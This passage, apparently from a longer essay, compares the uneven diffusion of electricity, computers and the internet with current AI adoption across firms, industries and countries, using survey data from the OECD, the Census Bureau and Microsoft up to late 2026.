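Countries could catch up quickly too. Britain had many small electricity suppliers until Parliament set up the Central Electricity Board in 1926, and most of the national grid was built between 1929 and 1933. By the end of the 1930s, British factories used electric power about as widely as American ones. Japanese industry was already more electrified than American industry by 1930. Many small Japanese workshops had not yet mechanised, so they had no steam plant to scrap, and small electric motors allowed weavers and match producers to buy machines that had previously been practical only in large factories.

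Similar adoption still led to different results. Manufacturing productivity grew by 5.3 percent a year in the United States in the 1920s and 4.3 percent in Japan, but by only 1.9 percent in Britain between 1924 and 1937. David and Wright suggest that American firms were used to organising work around high wages, and could hire many people with a secondary education who could keep learning new routines. Britain's apprenticeships were in decline, and nothing comparable had replaced them.

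### Town and farm

American farms got electricity much later than towns, but the gap eventually almost closed. *Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification* (Lewis and Severnini, 2017) reports that the share of non-farm homes with electricity rose from 5 percent in 1900 to 85 percent in 1930, when fewer than 10 percent of farms had it, and that nearly all farms had it by 1960. In 1950, 22.3 percent of farm homes had no electric light, compared with 1.2 percent of urban homes, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *United States Summary* for that year.

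Power companies stayed away from farms because of the cost. A mile of line could serve 50 to 200 customers in a city but only about three in rural areas. The Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond reports that utilities put the cost of reaching farms as high as $2,000 a mile, or more than $30,000 in 2020 dollars. In one trial, the industry's association supervised lines to 359 families and lost $8,000 on an investment of $94,000.

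Farmers wanted electricity. Eight Minnesota farms in an experiment between 1923 and 1928 used 50 percent more of it than the organisers had predicted. Lewis and Severnini estimate that an average rural household would have given up 24 percent of a year's income to be connected. In 1935 the federal government set up the Rural Electrification Administration, which made cheap loans for power lines and household wiring. *Flip the Switch*, a study of these loans, reports that the number of farm homes with electricity doubled within five years.

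Being late still had lasting consequences. Lewis and Severnini compared rural counties that gained a large power plant nearby at different dates between 1930 and 1960. Rural customers used less than a tenth of the power from these plants, so companies rarely chose sites with farmers in mind, and early access was largely luck. By 2000, counties that had gained access early had 15 percent more people than similar counties that had gained it late, even though every county had had power for about forty years. Some of this growth may have come from people leaving other counties. The study therefore shows that a temporary lead can have a lasting effect on where people live and work, but not that it makes the country as a whole richer.

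Many people in poor countries still have no electricity. Lewis and Severnini put the number without it at 1.2 billion when they wrote, and the World Bank and its partner agencies put it at about 666 million in 2023. But getting connected doesn't guarantee that people will use much electricity. Masselus (2024) found that households with electricity in one country in sub-Saharan Africa consumed about as little in 2022 as in 2013. Most used it for lighting and charging phones. Only 23 percent owned any electric appliance besides a lamp, phone or radio, usually a television. Most businesses got a connection, but there was no sign that many new ones had started because of it.

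The effects were still small after nine years. Earlier studies had also found small effects, and one response was that the benefits needed more time. American farmers in the 1930s could borrow money for wiring and appliances, and they had cows to milk by machine and fields to irrigate with electric pumps. A household that can afford only a lamp has little reason to use more power, even after years of being connected.

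### Computers and the productivity paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Others called this the *productivity paradox*. In his essay on the dynamo, David suggested that it arose because businesses had bought computers but had not yet reorganised around them.

Computers and related office machines supplied less than 2 percent of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1979, and 13.8 percent in 1990. David and Wright compare computers' share in the late 1980s with the extent of factory electrification at the start of the twentieth century, twenty years before the productivity surge. They also liken early personal computers to group drive. Large organisations often used the computers as terminals for existing mainframes, a task that took a small fraction of their power.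 Staff produced more reports and better-looking documents, but departments divided up the work much as before. Some real improvements, such as airlines taking reservations at any hour, did not show up in the statistics.

Computers seem to have spread less evenly than electricity. Jovanovic and Rousseau calculated the share of computer equipment and software in the capital stock of 62 American industries between 1960 and 2001. This share had passed 5 percent by 1975 in the six leading industries, while some others made little use of computers until after 1985. The ranking of industries by this share also changed more than it had for electricity, with a rank correlation of 0.56 between 1961 and 2001.

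The two measures are not directly comparable, though. Electricity can provide all of a factory's power, but computers will never make up most of a railway's capital, however much it relies on them, because it also owns track and trains. Some of the unevenness that Jovanovic and Rousseau found therefore reflects how much heavy equipment an industry needs. Equipment needs are a weaker explanation for their evidence that the laggards started late.

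Price had surprisingly little effect on the speed of adoption. Electricity became about ten times cheaper relative to other prices during the twentieth century, while computers became about ten thousand times cheaper in forty years, after allowing for their greater power. Yet American households adopted the personal computer about as quickly as they had adopted electricity, and businesses adopted computers more slowly. Jovanovic and Rousseau suggest that a rapidly falling price gives buyers a reason to wait, and that learning to use a computer was a large obstacle. If a similar pattern held for AI, a fall in the price of using a model would be a poor guide to how soon slow industries adopted it.

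American productivity growth picked up after 1995. In *Information Technology and the U.S. Productivity Revival* (2002), Kevin Stiroh, then an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, traced virtually all of the improvement to industries that made information technology or used it most intensively. The economist Arnold Harberger compared growth that is spread across industries to yeast, and growth that appears in scattered places to mushrooms. David and Wright find that manufacturing productivity in the 1920s followed the yeast pattern, while the productivity gains of the 1970s and 1980s followed the mushroom pattern, which suggests that general-purpose technologies can produce either.

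European firms bought computers as well, but without a comparable acceleration in productivity. *Americans Do IT Better* (2012), by Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen, examines why by comparing American-owned multinationals operating in Europe with other multinationals there, which faced the same laws, wages and customers. The American-owned ones got more out of their technology. When an American multinational took over an establishment, the productivity of its computers rose, which did not happen after takeovers by multinationals from other countries. Bloom and his colleagues attribute most of the advantage to how American firms hired, promoted, rewarded and dismissed people.

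That result matters for coexistence because it implies that the boundary between fast and slow need not follow national borders. Two offices in the same British town, with the same computers, could be on different paths because they had different owners. It also suggests that one way a fast regime spreads is through well-run firms buying badly run ones, although takeovers do not happen everywhere and many public services cannot be bought.

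A wider comparison of firms suggests that such gaps can grow for years. *The Best versus the Rest* (2016), a study by Dan Andrews, Chiara Criscuolo and Peter Gal for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), compared the most productive 5 percent of firms in each industry with the rest. Between 2001 and 2013, output per worker in manufacturing grew by 2.8 percent a year among the leaders and 0.6 percent among the others, or 39 percent and 7 percent over the whole period. The leading group was not made up of the same firms every year, so these figures do not show that any particular laggard was stuck. They also do not show that computers caused the gap, since weaker competition could have let poorly performing firms survive.

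### The internet

Businesses across the United States had basic internet access by 2000, and many commentators expected distance to matter less because a firm in a small town could reach the same customers and suppliers as one in San Francisco. In *The Internet and Local Wages* (2012), Chris Forman, Avi Goldfarb and Shane Greenstein tested whether the internet had helped poorer places. They compared wage growth between 1995 and 2000 with firms' use of more advanced applications, such as coordinating with suppliers, and set aside simple uses such as e-mail and browsing.

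Advanced internet use went along with substantially faster wage growth in only about 6 percent of counties. These counties already had large populations, high incomes, well-educated workers and a good deal of information technology before 1995. The internet accounted for more than half of the difference in wage growth between them and the other counties. Elsewhere, local wages did not rise much even where firms adopted the same applications. One likely reason is that these places had fewer programmers and consultants who could adapt the technology to a particular business.

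The study covers only five years at the start of the technology's life, and it shows an association, so something else about those counties might have raised both wages and internet use. The gaps between counties might also have shrunk later, as the differences between factories did after peaking halfway through electrification. Still, the finding contradicts the idea that a network open to everyone will by itself narrow the gaps between places.

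The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, estimated that 2.2 billion people, roughly a quarter of humanity, were offline in 2025. In high-income countries 94 percent of people were online, compared with 23 percent in low-income countries. An online service cannot directly reach the other 77 percent of people in low-income countries, although it may still affect them through an employer, a clinic or a government office.

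### When technologies arrive, and how much countries use them

*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) makes the widest historical comparison, covering 25 technologies, from spinning machines to the internet, in 139 countries over two centuries. It measures two quantities separately. The *adoption lag* is the number of years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. The *intensity of use* is how much the country uses the technology in the long run. A simple count of machines combines the two.

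Few governments recorded the date on which the first telephone or tractor crossed the border, so Comin and Mestieri work it out from the shape of the later data. They build on a method that Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn published in 2010. In simplified form, it assumes that

log of use = intensity + effect of national income + common trend + b × log(years since arrival)

where b is a number that is the same in every country for a given technology. The last term climbs steeply at first and then flattens, because going from one year to two adds as much to a logarithm as going from twenty to forty. If a country's curve is still bending sharply in 1960, while another country's has nearly straightened out, the technology must have arrived more recently in the first country. This gives the lag. Once both curves have straightened, any remaining difference in height that income and general conditions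 in the two countries do not explain is a difference in intensity.

On a graph, a longer lag moves the whole curve to the right and a lower intensity moves it down. A country that starts late will eventually catch up with the leaders if its intensity is high, but a country with low intensity will not, even if it starts early.

The method needs data from while the curve is still bending. Without such data, estimates were often impossible or too imprecise, and Comin and Mestieri kept 1,189 of 1,841 country-technology pairs. The average lag was 42 years, ranging from 130 years for spinning machines to 49 for telephones, 47 for electricity, 14 for both personal computers and mobile phones, and 6 for the internet. In a shorter account of the same research, Comin (2016) adds that mobile phones and the internet reached rich and poor countries very few years apart.

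Intensity went the other way. The trends that Comin and Mestieri fitted imply these typical values for "Western" countries (western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and also Japan) and for all others:

| Year of invention | Lag in Western countries | Lag elsewhere | Intensity elsewhere, compared with Western countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 years | 79 years | 55% |
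| 1900 | 20 years | 34 years | 37% |
| 1980 | 11 years | 14 years | 25% |

A technology invented in 1820 typically reached non-Western countries 42 years later than Western ones. For one invented in 1980, the lag was under four years, but the gap in how much people used it was far wider than for the 1820 technology.

Average incomes in Western countries were 1.9 times those elsewhere in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. When Comin and Mestieri put their estimates into a model of economic growth, differences in diffusion alone multiplied the gap by 2.9, while the actual gap grew almost fourfold. Differences in lags accounted for much of the modelled widening in the nineteenth century, and differences in intensity for much of it in the twentieth. Comin and Mestieri do not try to explain why intensity diverged, and their measure does not separate possible causes such as taxes, powerful interest groups,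 missing roads and lack of credit.

The gap in intensity has widened less regularly than the table suggests. The year of invention explains only about 11 percent of the variation in intensity outside the West, and much of the deterioration came early. Countries in the sample used spinning machines on average at 83 percent of the Western level, cars at 27 percent, tractors at 30 percent, personal computers at 55 percent, and mobile phones and the internet at just under 50 percent. These averages can't be compared exactly, because they cover different sets of countries and the internet data came from only 42. But they give no reason to think that each new technology must be more unequal than the last. Comin and Mestieri also consider whether there was a single break around 1860 instead of a steady decline, and find that the steady decline fits somewhat better.

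The safer conclusion is that the quick arrival of a technology has not led to equal use. This casts doubt on the common argument that AI's economic effects will arrive everywhere at about the same time because people in nearly every country got access to chatbots within months.

### How counting users can hide divergence

Most statistics on a new technology measure the share of people or firms that use it at all. That share cannot exceed 100 percent, so the gap between leaders and laggards must eventually stop growing, and it will close if the laggards keep adding users. The amount each user consumes has no such limit.

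In a hypothetical rich country, 40 percent of households have electricity and each connected household uses 100 units a year, while in a poor country 10 percent have it and each uses 50. Averaged over all households, that is 40 units against 5, a ratio of eight to one. Thirty years later, everyone in the rich country has electricity and each household uses 2,000 units, while in the poor country 80 percent have it and each uses 100. The average is now 2,000 units against 80, a ratio of twenty-five to one. A report on access alone would correctly describe rapid convergence, from 40 percent against 10 to 100 against 80, but would miss the widening gap in use.

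The households that Masselus studied are close to this example, since they count as electrified but mostly use power for a lamp and a phone. A survey that asks firms whether they use AI has the same weakness, because it counts a solicitor who occasionally asks a chatbot to shorten a letter the same as a software company whose AI agents write nearly all its code.

Measures of how much people use a technology also have faults. A modern lamp gives more light than an old bulb for a fraction of the electricity, so a household that switches will consume less and be better off. Use can also rise because a technology is wasteful. Forman and his colleagues found places where firms' advanced use of the internet had little effect on wages. Establishing whether two industries or countries are in different regimes requires measuring what people do with the technology and what changes as a result, which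 is harder and more expensive than asking whether they have it.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

David and Wright warn against predicting the future of computers from the curve for electricity. Each technology's path depended on wars, laws, investment booms and what people expected at the time, and a close match between two sets of figures may be a coincidence. There are also very few cases, and because economists identify general-purpose technologies in hindsight, the list leaves out inventions that looked equally promising but had little effect.

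The most obvious difference is that AI may help to improve itself, whereas electric motors contributed little to the design of better motors. The difference is partly one of degree, since engineers have long used computers to design better computers. A factory owner in 1910 could reasonably expect motors to do much the same job ten years later. But if AI came to do most of the research on AI, as in the feedback loop that Cunningham and colleagues model, the technology could change a great deal while a slow industry was still adapting to an early version.

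AI may also be able to help plan the changes needed to use it. Electrification took decades partly because people had to work out plans for single-storey factories. An AI system that could study a company, redesign its procedures and write the software it needed might shorten this stage to months, but that would remove only some of the delays that slowed electrification.

Many factory owners kept their shafts and belts because a working plant was too valuable to demolish, and better advice would not have changed that. The same reasoning applies to a hospital with a ten-year contract for its records system, but much less to a firm whose main equipment is laptops. On this evidence, AI that can reorganise work should widen the difference between offices and heavy industry at first, even if it speeds up both.

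Another difference is that AI arrives over existing networks. Anyone already online can use a chatbot without waiting for a new line, so they largely avoid the kind of delay that separated American towns from the countryside for a generation. But even before AI, adoption lags had shrunk to a few years, and the remaining differences were in how heavily people used a technology, which existing networks do little to change. Heavy use of AI also requires computing power, which somebody has to build and users have to pay for, much as households with an electricity connection still pay for each unit they use.

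History also offers no examples of the extreme speeds in some AI scenarios. Productivity in American manufacturing rose 76 percent in its best decade, whereas world output doubles in four years in Christiano's slow takeoff. Nobody has observed whether schools, farms and poor countries can stay on a separate path while the economy around them grows that fast.

Uneven timing is nevertheless well supported. It appears among factories, homes, counties and countries, in data that different researchers collected for different purposes, and for technologies that needed new wires as well as those that did not. It would be surprising if AI affected every industry and country at once. The burden of proof is on forecasters who expect this, and they could reasonably meet it by arguing that AI can remove particular obstacles.

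The evidence for permanent unevenness is much weaker. American farms caught up with towns within about thirty years of 1930, and British factories caught up with American ones in less time. Gaps in how intensively the technology is used have lasted far longer, but even a gap that has lasted a century can close. Japan's factories first borrowed the technology and later used it more fully than its inventors did. The data show how long differences lasted under the conditions of the time, but they don't show that a slow industry must stay slow.

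Diffusion data are least informative about political outcomes. In the 1920s, holding companies ran large regional electricity networks in the United States while thousands of separate factories used the power, so supply was becoming concentrated as use spread. A graph of electric motor adoption shows only the spread. Diffusion data also do not show what the owners of a technology do to people who lack it. In 1853, American steam warships entered Edo Bay and pressed Japan to open its ports, but a table of adoption lags would show only that Japan had not yet adopted the steamship.

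## AI use and its effects across industries, firms and countries today

Statistics on AI now cover enough years to show some change. In most countries and industries, AI users are still a minority, and many of them use it lightly. But in AI research, software and mathematics, AI has drastically changed the work within a year or two. An industry with low use may be on the same path as these fields but a few years behind, or it may be on a different path. Distinguishing between the two requires figures from several years and attention to what each survey counts as use.

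### Where change has been fastest

The best evidence on AI research concerns a single company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on METR's main measure, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

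METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. If Anthropic is now moving 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without it the company would be moving only about 20 percent faster than before. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change, and it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

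That extrapolation depends heavily on an uncertain number. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Because the tasks mostly have clear answers, the estimate supports the narrow acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues thought likely, but gives little evidence of whether AI is also improving faster at messier work.

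Software is the first big commercial field to feel the effects. *17.8% of the world used AI in Q1 2026* reports Microsoft figures for that quarter showing developer activity up 78 percent in a year. A rise that large in one year is unusual for an established profession, though more activity does not necessarily mean better software.

Mathematics changed even more abruptly. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 open problems, and withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, Retraction Watch reported. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step,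 and the Lean community certified it the next day. On 24 November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that settled how fast the minimum work needed to multiply two large grids of numbers grows with their size, a question on which people had made slow progress for decades.

Steady improvement can produce a jump like this. Suppose a proof needs 200 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 98 percent of the time will finish the proof less than 2 percent of the time. At 99.5 percent it succeeds 37 percent of the time, and at 99.9 percent it succeeds 82 percent of the time. Lean helps further by letting a model find and correct its own mistakes. A count of famous problems solved by AI would have stayed near zero for years and then risen sharply.

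Even in mathematics, OpenAI's model made progress on fewer than one in ten of the roughly 4,000 problems it was given. And since very few people work as research mathematicians, a revolution in their field hardly affects national output or employment. Mathematics is a very clear example of AI capability taking off quickly in one field while the rest of the economy carries on as usual.

### How many firms use AI

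The U.S. Census Bureau surveys a representative sample of American businesses every two weeks. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share using AI at 17 to 20 percent between December 2025 and early May 2026. The OECD (2026) collects comparable figures from its member countries, most of them rich. It reports that the share of firms using AI rose from 8.7 percent in 2023 to 14.2 percent in 2024 and 20.2 percent in 2025.

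The two figures of about 20 percent cover different kinds of firm. The American survey includes businesses with a handful of employees, while the OECD's average leaves out those with fewer than ten (Gibson, 2026, *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations*). Each average also combines very different groups. The American industry and size figures below come from Your AI Reference's *Census data shows AI adoption gap between large and small U.S. firms* (2026), and the manufacturing figure comes from the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform.

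| Group | Period | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| US firms with 250 or more employees | to May 2026 | 37% |
| US firms with up to four employees | to May 2026 | under 20% |
| US information industry | to May 2026 | 39.7% |
| US finance and insurance | to May 2026 | 33.9% |
| OECD firms with 250 or more employees | 2025 | 52.0% |
| OECD small firms | 2025 | 17.4% |
| OECD information and communication firms | 2025 | 57.3% |
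| OECD professional and scientific services | 2025 | 36.8% |
| OECD manufacturing | 2025 | 19.1% |

In Sweden, 87.9 percent of information and communication firms use AI, so adoption in that industry is nearly complete by this measure. Adoption among American wholesalers is below the national average, and Distribution Strategy Group's *Census Bureau Data Show Wholesale Trade Lagging National AI Adoption Rate* (2026) describes a widening gap among them, as big distributors expand their use of AI and many smaller ones have barely started.

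Small changes in a survey's wording can change all these numbers. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services". The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that the bureau then began asking about "any of its business functions". A bakery that used a chatbot to write its advertisements could truthfully have answered no in October and yes in December. The older and newer figures are therefore not one continuous series, and part of the surge between them comes from the new wording.

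Adoption figures depend just as much on who answers the survey, so gaps between groups are meaningful only within a single survey. The OECD's official statistics show that 17 percent of small firms and 30 percent of medium-sized ones use AI, but the figure was 61 percent in a separate survey of small and medium-sized firms, described in Inc. Arabia's *A New OECD Report Finds AI Adoption Rising Among SMEs*. OECD's *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* says that this sample of just over 2,000 firms in 12 countries was not representative. The World Bank gives another American figure, 43 percent of firms, in its comparison with India.

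Counting firms also gives a two-person plumbing business the same weight as a bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which draws on a special supplement to the Census Bureau's survey, finds that 18 percent of American firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, but these firms employed 32 percent of workers. Surveys of individuals show more use. In the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026), 41 percent of American workers said in November 2025 that they used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) for work, up from 33 percent in August 2024. Some of them probably use it without the knowledge of their employer, or at least of the person who fills in the firm's survey.

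### How much they use it

Most firms that use AI have so far used it for only a small part of their work. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57 percent of adopters used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales. In the OECD's survey of smaller businesses, 76 percent of users counted as "AI novices". Adoption is much higher among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, where 50 to 60 percent use AI in at least one function, though not necessarily in many.

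Spending gives some idea of how heavily AI is used. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026. The share of OECD firms using AI rose by only 42 percent in 2025. The comparison is loose because revenue also comes from consumers and from countries outside the OECD, but new users can hardly explain a rise of that size. Many existing users must be paying far more than before, or paying for the first time.

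If heavy users account for most of this spending, the gap between firms is growing much faster than adoption surveys suggest. Todd's totals do not show who is paying, but figures on spending per employee, by industry and firm size, could confirm this.

### Differences between countries

Microsoft publishes the broadest comparison of countries, estimating the share of working-age people who use AI in 147 economies. According to *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft uses anonymised data from devices that run its software to count how many people use AI tools, then adjusts for how many people in each country own such devices and how many rely on phones. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that some countries get a regional average because they have too little data of their own, and that coverage of Russia,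 Iran and parts of China is thin.

In the second quarter of 2026, 18.8 percent of people aged 15 to 64 worldwide used generative AI, up from 17.8 percent in the first quarter, according to the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026). The United Arab Emirates led with 73.3 percent, followed by Singapore with 64.3 percent and Ireland with 49.9 percent. In Thailand the share was 13.4 percent. The United States ranked 21st, with 33.0 percent, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome (2026). American companies build many of the best models, so a country can evidently lead in developing AI and still lag well behind in using it.

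Rankings also change. AI use rose from 37.1 to 40.6 percent in South Korea in a single quarter, and from 22.5 to 24.7 percent in Japan. But the gap between rich and poor countries has grown. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) put AI use at 22.9 percent in the "Global North" and 13.1 percent in the "Global South" in the first half of 2025, a gap of 9.8 percentage points. By the second quarter of 2026, the shares were 28.8 and 16.2 percent, and the gap was 12.6 points.

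Countries may differ more in what they do with AI than in whether they use it. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* reports that about 23 percent of registered firms in India say they use some form of AI, compared with 43 percent in the United States, and that the gap is wider for advanced applications. Comin and Mestieri found the same pattern for earlier technologies.

Microsoft's method could also miss use in the poorest places. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) describes "small AI", cheap tools that work through text messages, voice calls and basic phones. A farmer who gets a better weather forecast by text message benefits from AI without opening an AI website or app, so figures based on computers running Microsoft's software would probably not include them.

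### Effects on productivity and work

Research by the European Investment Bank, which Ipsos (2026) summarises, found that labour productivity was 4 percent higher in EU and American firms that had adopted AI, with no reduction in employment in the short run. Part of the difference in comparisons like this may predate the adoption of AI. *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI*, a study of 15 OECD countries, attributes part of the higher productivity of firms that use advanced technologies to better-educated staff and earlier investment in digital systems.

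The clearest signs of harm so far are among young workers. In *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford University found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

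The French results can be reconciled because hiring can change long before headcount does. Suppose a firm with 1,000 employees replaces 100 leavers a year, 30 of them with young recruits. If it hires a fifth fewer young people and changes nothing else, its workforce shrinks by 6 people in a year, or 0.6 percent. Six young people would miss out on jobs, but nobody would notice the change in a national total.

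The Canadian finding is a more serious challenge. If young people are also struggling to get jobs that AI hardly affects, something else is reducing hiring, at least in part. An obvious candidate is the rise in interest rates in 2022, the year ChatGPT was released. A weak economy can hurt new recruits first in any occupation, because leaving a post empty is cheaper than dismissing someone. But AI could still be having a smaller effect alongside a general slump. Studies that compare exposed and unexposed jobs within the same firms would separate the two effects better than national trends can.

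OECD's *The employment impact of AI*, published in December 2026, draws on responses from employers and workers in 14 countries. Few firms say that AI has played a major part in cutting staff, and most employers expect no such cuts soon. The risk of job cuts appears larger for early-career workers, low-skilled workers and people at large employers. These findings are consistent with AI having different effects within the same office, where an experienced accountant may have a secure job that has become easier while a graduate cannot get the job that used to lead to that position.

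### What causes the gaps

AI has moved fastest in fields that produce work computers can check, such as code and proofs. Easy checking lets AI companies use the results of millions of attempts to train models, and it lets users trust an answer without redoing the work. A merger agreement has neither advantage because computers can't easily check it. If this explanation is right, AI use will spread fastest into tasks such as bookkeeping, where mistakes show up quickly, and more slowly into tasks whose results take years to appear.

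Much of the difference in AI use between countries comes from older technologies. In the Global North, 90.1 percent of people have internet access and 70.1 percent have digital skills, compared with 65.7 and 48.2 percent in the Global South. In early 2026, the share of people using AI was 79 percent higher in the North. Dividing each region's share by its rate of internet access reduces the difference to about 30 percent, with 31 AI users per 100 people online in the North and 23 in the South. This adjustment is rough because places with poor connections also tend to have low incomes, but it suggests that AI is spreading much faster among people online in poor countries than the headline numbers imply.

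Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* also finds that, even after allowing for income and internet access, AI use is lower in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text. Models work less well in these languages because they have less data to learn from. Sub-Saharan Africa also has 18 percent of the world's people but only 0.6 percent of its data-centre capacity, by the World Bank's count. Countries can get round that shortage by paying for computing power abroad, but they can't import reliable electricity for every village clinic.

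*Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI* finds that large firms use more AI than small ones, even after taking industry into account, and that education and computing skills make adoption more likely. A company with 5,000 employees can spread the cost of a specialist, a legal review and a new records system over far more people than a company with 15, which needs much the same expertise. In *AI adoption matures, but still uneven in OECD firms*, Tilo (2026) reports that firms across the OECD cite these obstacles: missing expertise, cost, trouble connecting AI to existing systems, worries about data protection, and uncertainty about the law.

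Surveys that ask about obstacles to AI use are weak evidence about which obstacle matters most. A manager who sees no use for AI may cite data protection because it sounds more respectable. Regulation and liability probably limit AI use more in medicine than in retail, but a survey average across all industries hides that difference. For hospitals, comparing similar countries with different rules on who pays for an AI system's mistakes would be much more informative.

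Some people do not want to use generative AI. Among OECD residents aged 55 to 74, only 14 percent use it, compared with 68 percent of those aged 16 to 24. In the older group, 43 percent say they see no need for it, while only 12 percent cite a lack of skills. But the share of this age group that is online rose from 58 percent in 2015 to 87 percent in 2025, so older people's lack of interest in AI today is a poor guide to whether they will use it in ten years.

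These causes would last for different lengths of time. Better models could quickly remove some of them, such as the need for a specialist to set the system up. They might eventually make AI useful in languages with little text. Building electricity lines takes years. A liability rule can last until a legislature changes it, and better technology doesn't force the legislature to act by any particular date.

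### One shared curve or separate regimes

The use of a successful technology often follows an S-shaped curve, growing slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the last users join. In the simplest version, the logistic curve, the odds of using the technology (the share who use it divided by the share who do not) multiply by the same factor every year. If two groups follow the same logistic curve a few years apart, the ratio of their odds stays constant, while the percentage-point gap between their shares of users first grows and then shrinks.

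OECD's *AI Adoption by Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises* (2025) gives the shares of large and small firms using AI in 2024. The table shows them alongside the 2025 figures and Microsoft's figures for two groups of countries.

| | Firms, 2024 | Firms, 2025 | Countries, first half of 2025 | Countries, second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagging group (small firms; Global South) | 11.9% | 17.4% | 13.1% | 16.2% |
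| Leading group (large firms; Global North) | 40% | 52% | 22.9% | 28.8% |
| Difference in percentage points | 28 | 35 | 9.8 | 12.6 |
| Leading share divided by lagging share | 3.4 | 3.0 | 1.75 | 1.78 |
| Ratio of the odds | 4.9 | 5.1 | 1.97 | 2.09 |

The gap in AI use between large and small firms widened from 28 to 35 percentage points but narrowed as a ratio, from 3.4 to 3.0. The odds ratio barely changed, as it would if small firms were following the same curve as large firms after a delay. At their 2025 pace, small firms would reach large firms' current share in a little under four years. Industry data also fit this pattern. In 2025, AI use grew by 62.5 percent in hotels and restaurants and 59.1 percent in construction, compared with 42.4 percent across all firms, while growth slowed in information and communication. The industries with lower use could be catching up, but their percentage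 growth would also be faster if all industries were following the same curve with constant delays between them.

The gap between the Global North and the Global South has widened on all three measures, though only slightly on two. At its recent pace, the South would need a little over three years to reach the North's present share, and by then the North would have moved further ahead. The data cover barely more than a year, and Microsoft switched from half-yearly to quarterly figures during that time, so they are too limited to conclude that the countries are on separate paths. But they do count against the claim that AI is already closing the gap by itself.

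A bigger difficulty is that early figures reveal almost nothing about where a curve will level off. Imagine two industries in which 5 percent of firms use AI. In one, every firm will eventually adopt it, and in the other, only 40 percent ever will because the rest have no lawful or profitable use for it. With suitable growth rates, their shares develop like this:

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
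|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 100% | 5% | 8% | 12% | 18% | 36% | 85% |
| Ceiling of 40% | 5% | 8% | 12% | 17% | 27% | 39% |

After three years, no ordinary survey could tell these industries apart. After ten, one has changed almost completely, while most firms in the other have never used AI. The OECD has three years of averages, and the Census Bureau has about one year of answers to its current question. Much of the argument about whether AI will spread evenly therefore relies on data from the early years, when the lines on the graph overlap.

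A slowdown in AI adoption at a low level is therefore the most useful thing to look for, and small American firms may already be an example. Use among firms with fewer than 20 employees did not change meaningfully between December 2025 and May 2026, and Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size* still shows roughly one-fifth of the smallest firms using AI in August. If that share is still about 20 percent in 2028 and use among larger firms has kept rising, it will be hard to describe the small firms as merely late. Eight months is too short a period to draw that conclusion, particularly since many small businesses may be waiting for software they already pay for to include AI.

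The OECD's projection suggests that differences between firms will last. The OECD expects the share of large firms using AI in 2030 to be nearly 80 percent higher than the share of all firms, unless governments give smaller ones more help. Since the share of large firms can't exceed 100 percent, the share of all firms could then be at most about 56 percent. Extending the 2025 pace along logistic curves instead gives roughly 92 percent of large firms and 68 percent of all firms, a difference of only about 36 percent. The 2030 figures will therefore be a fair test of the two views on adoption, but not on depth of use.

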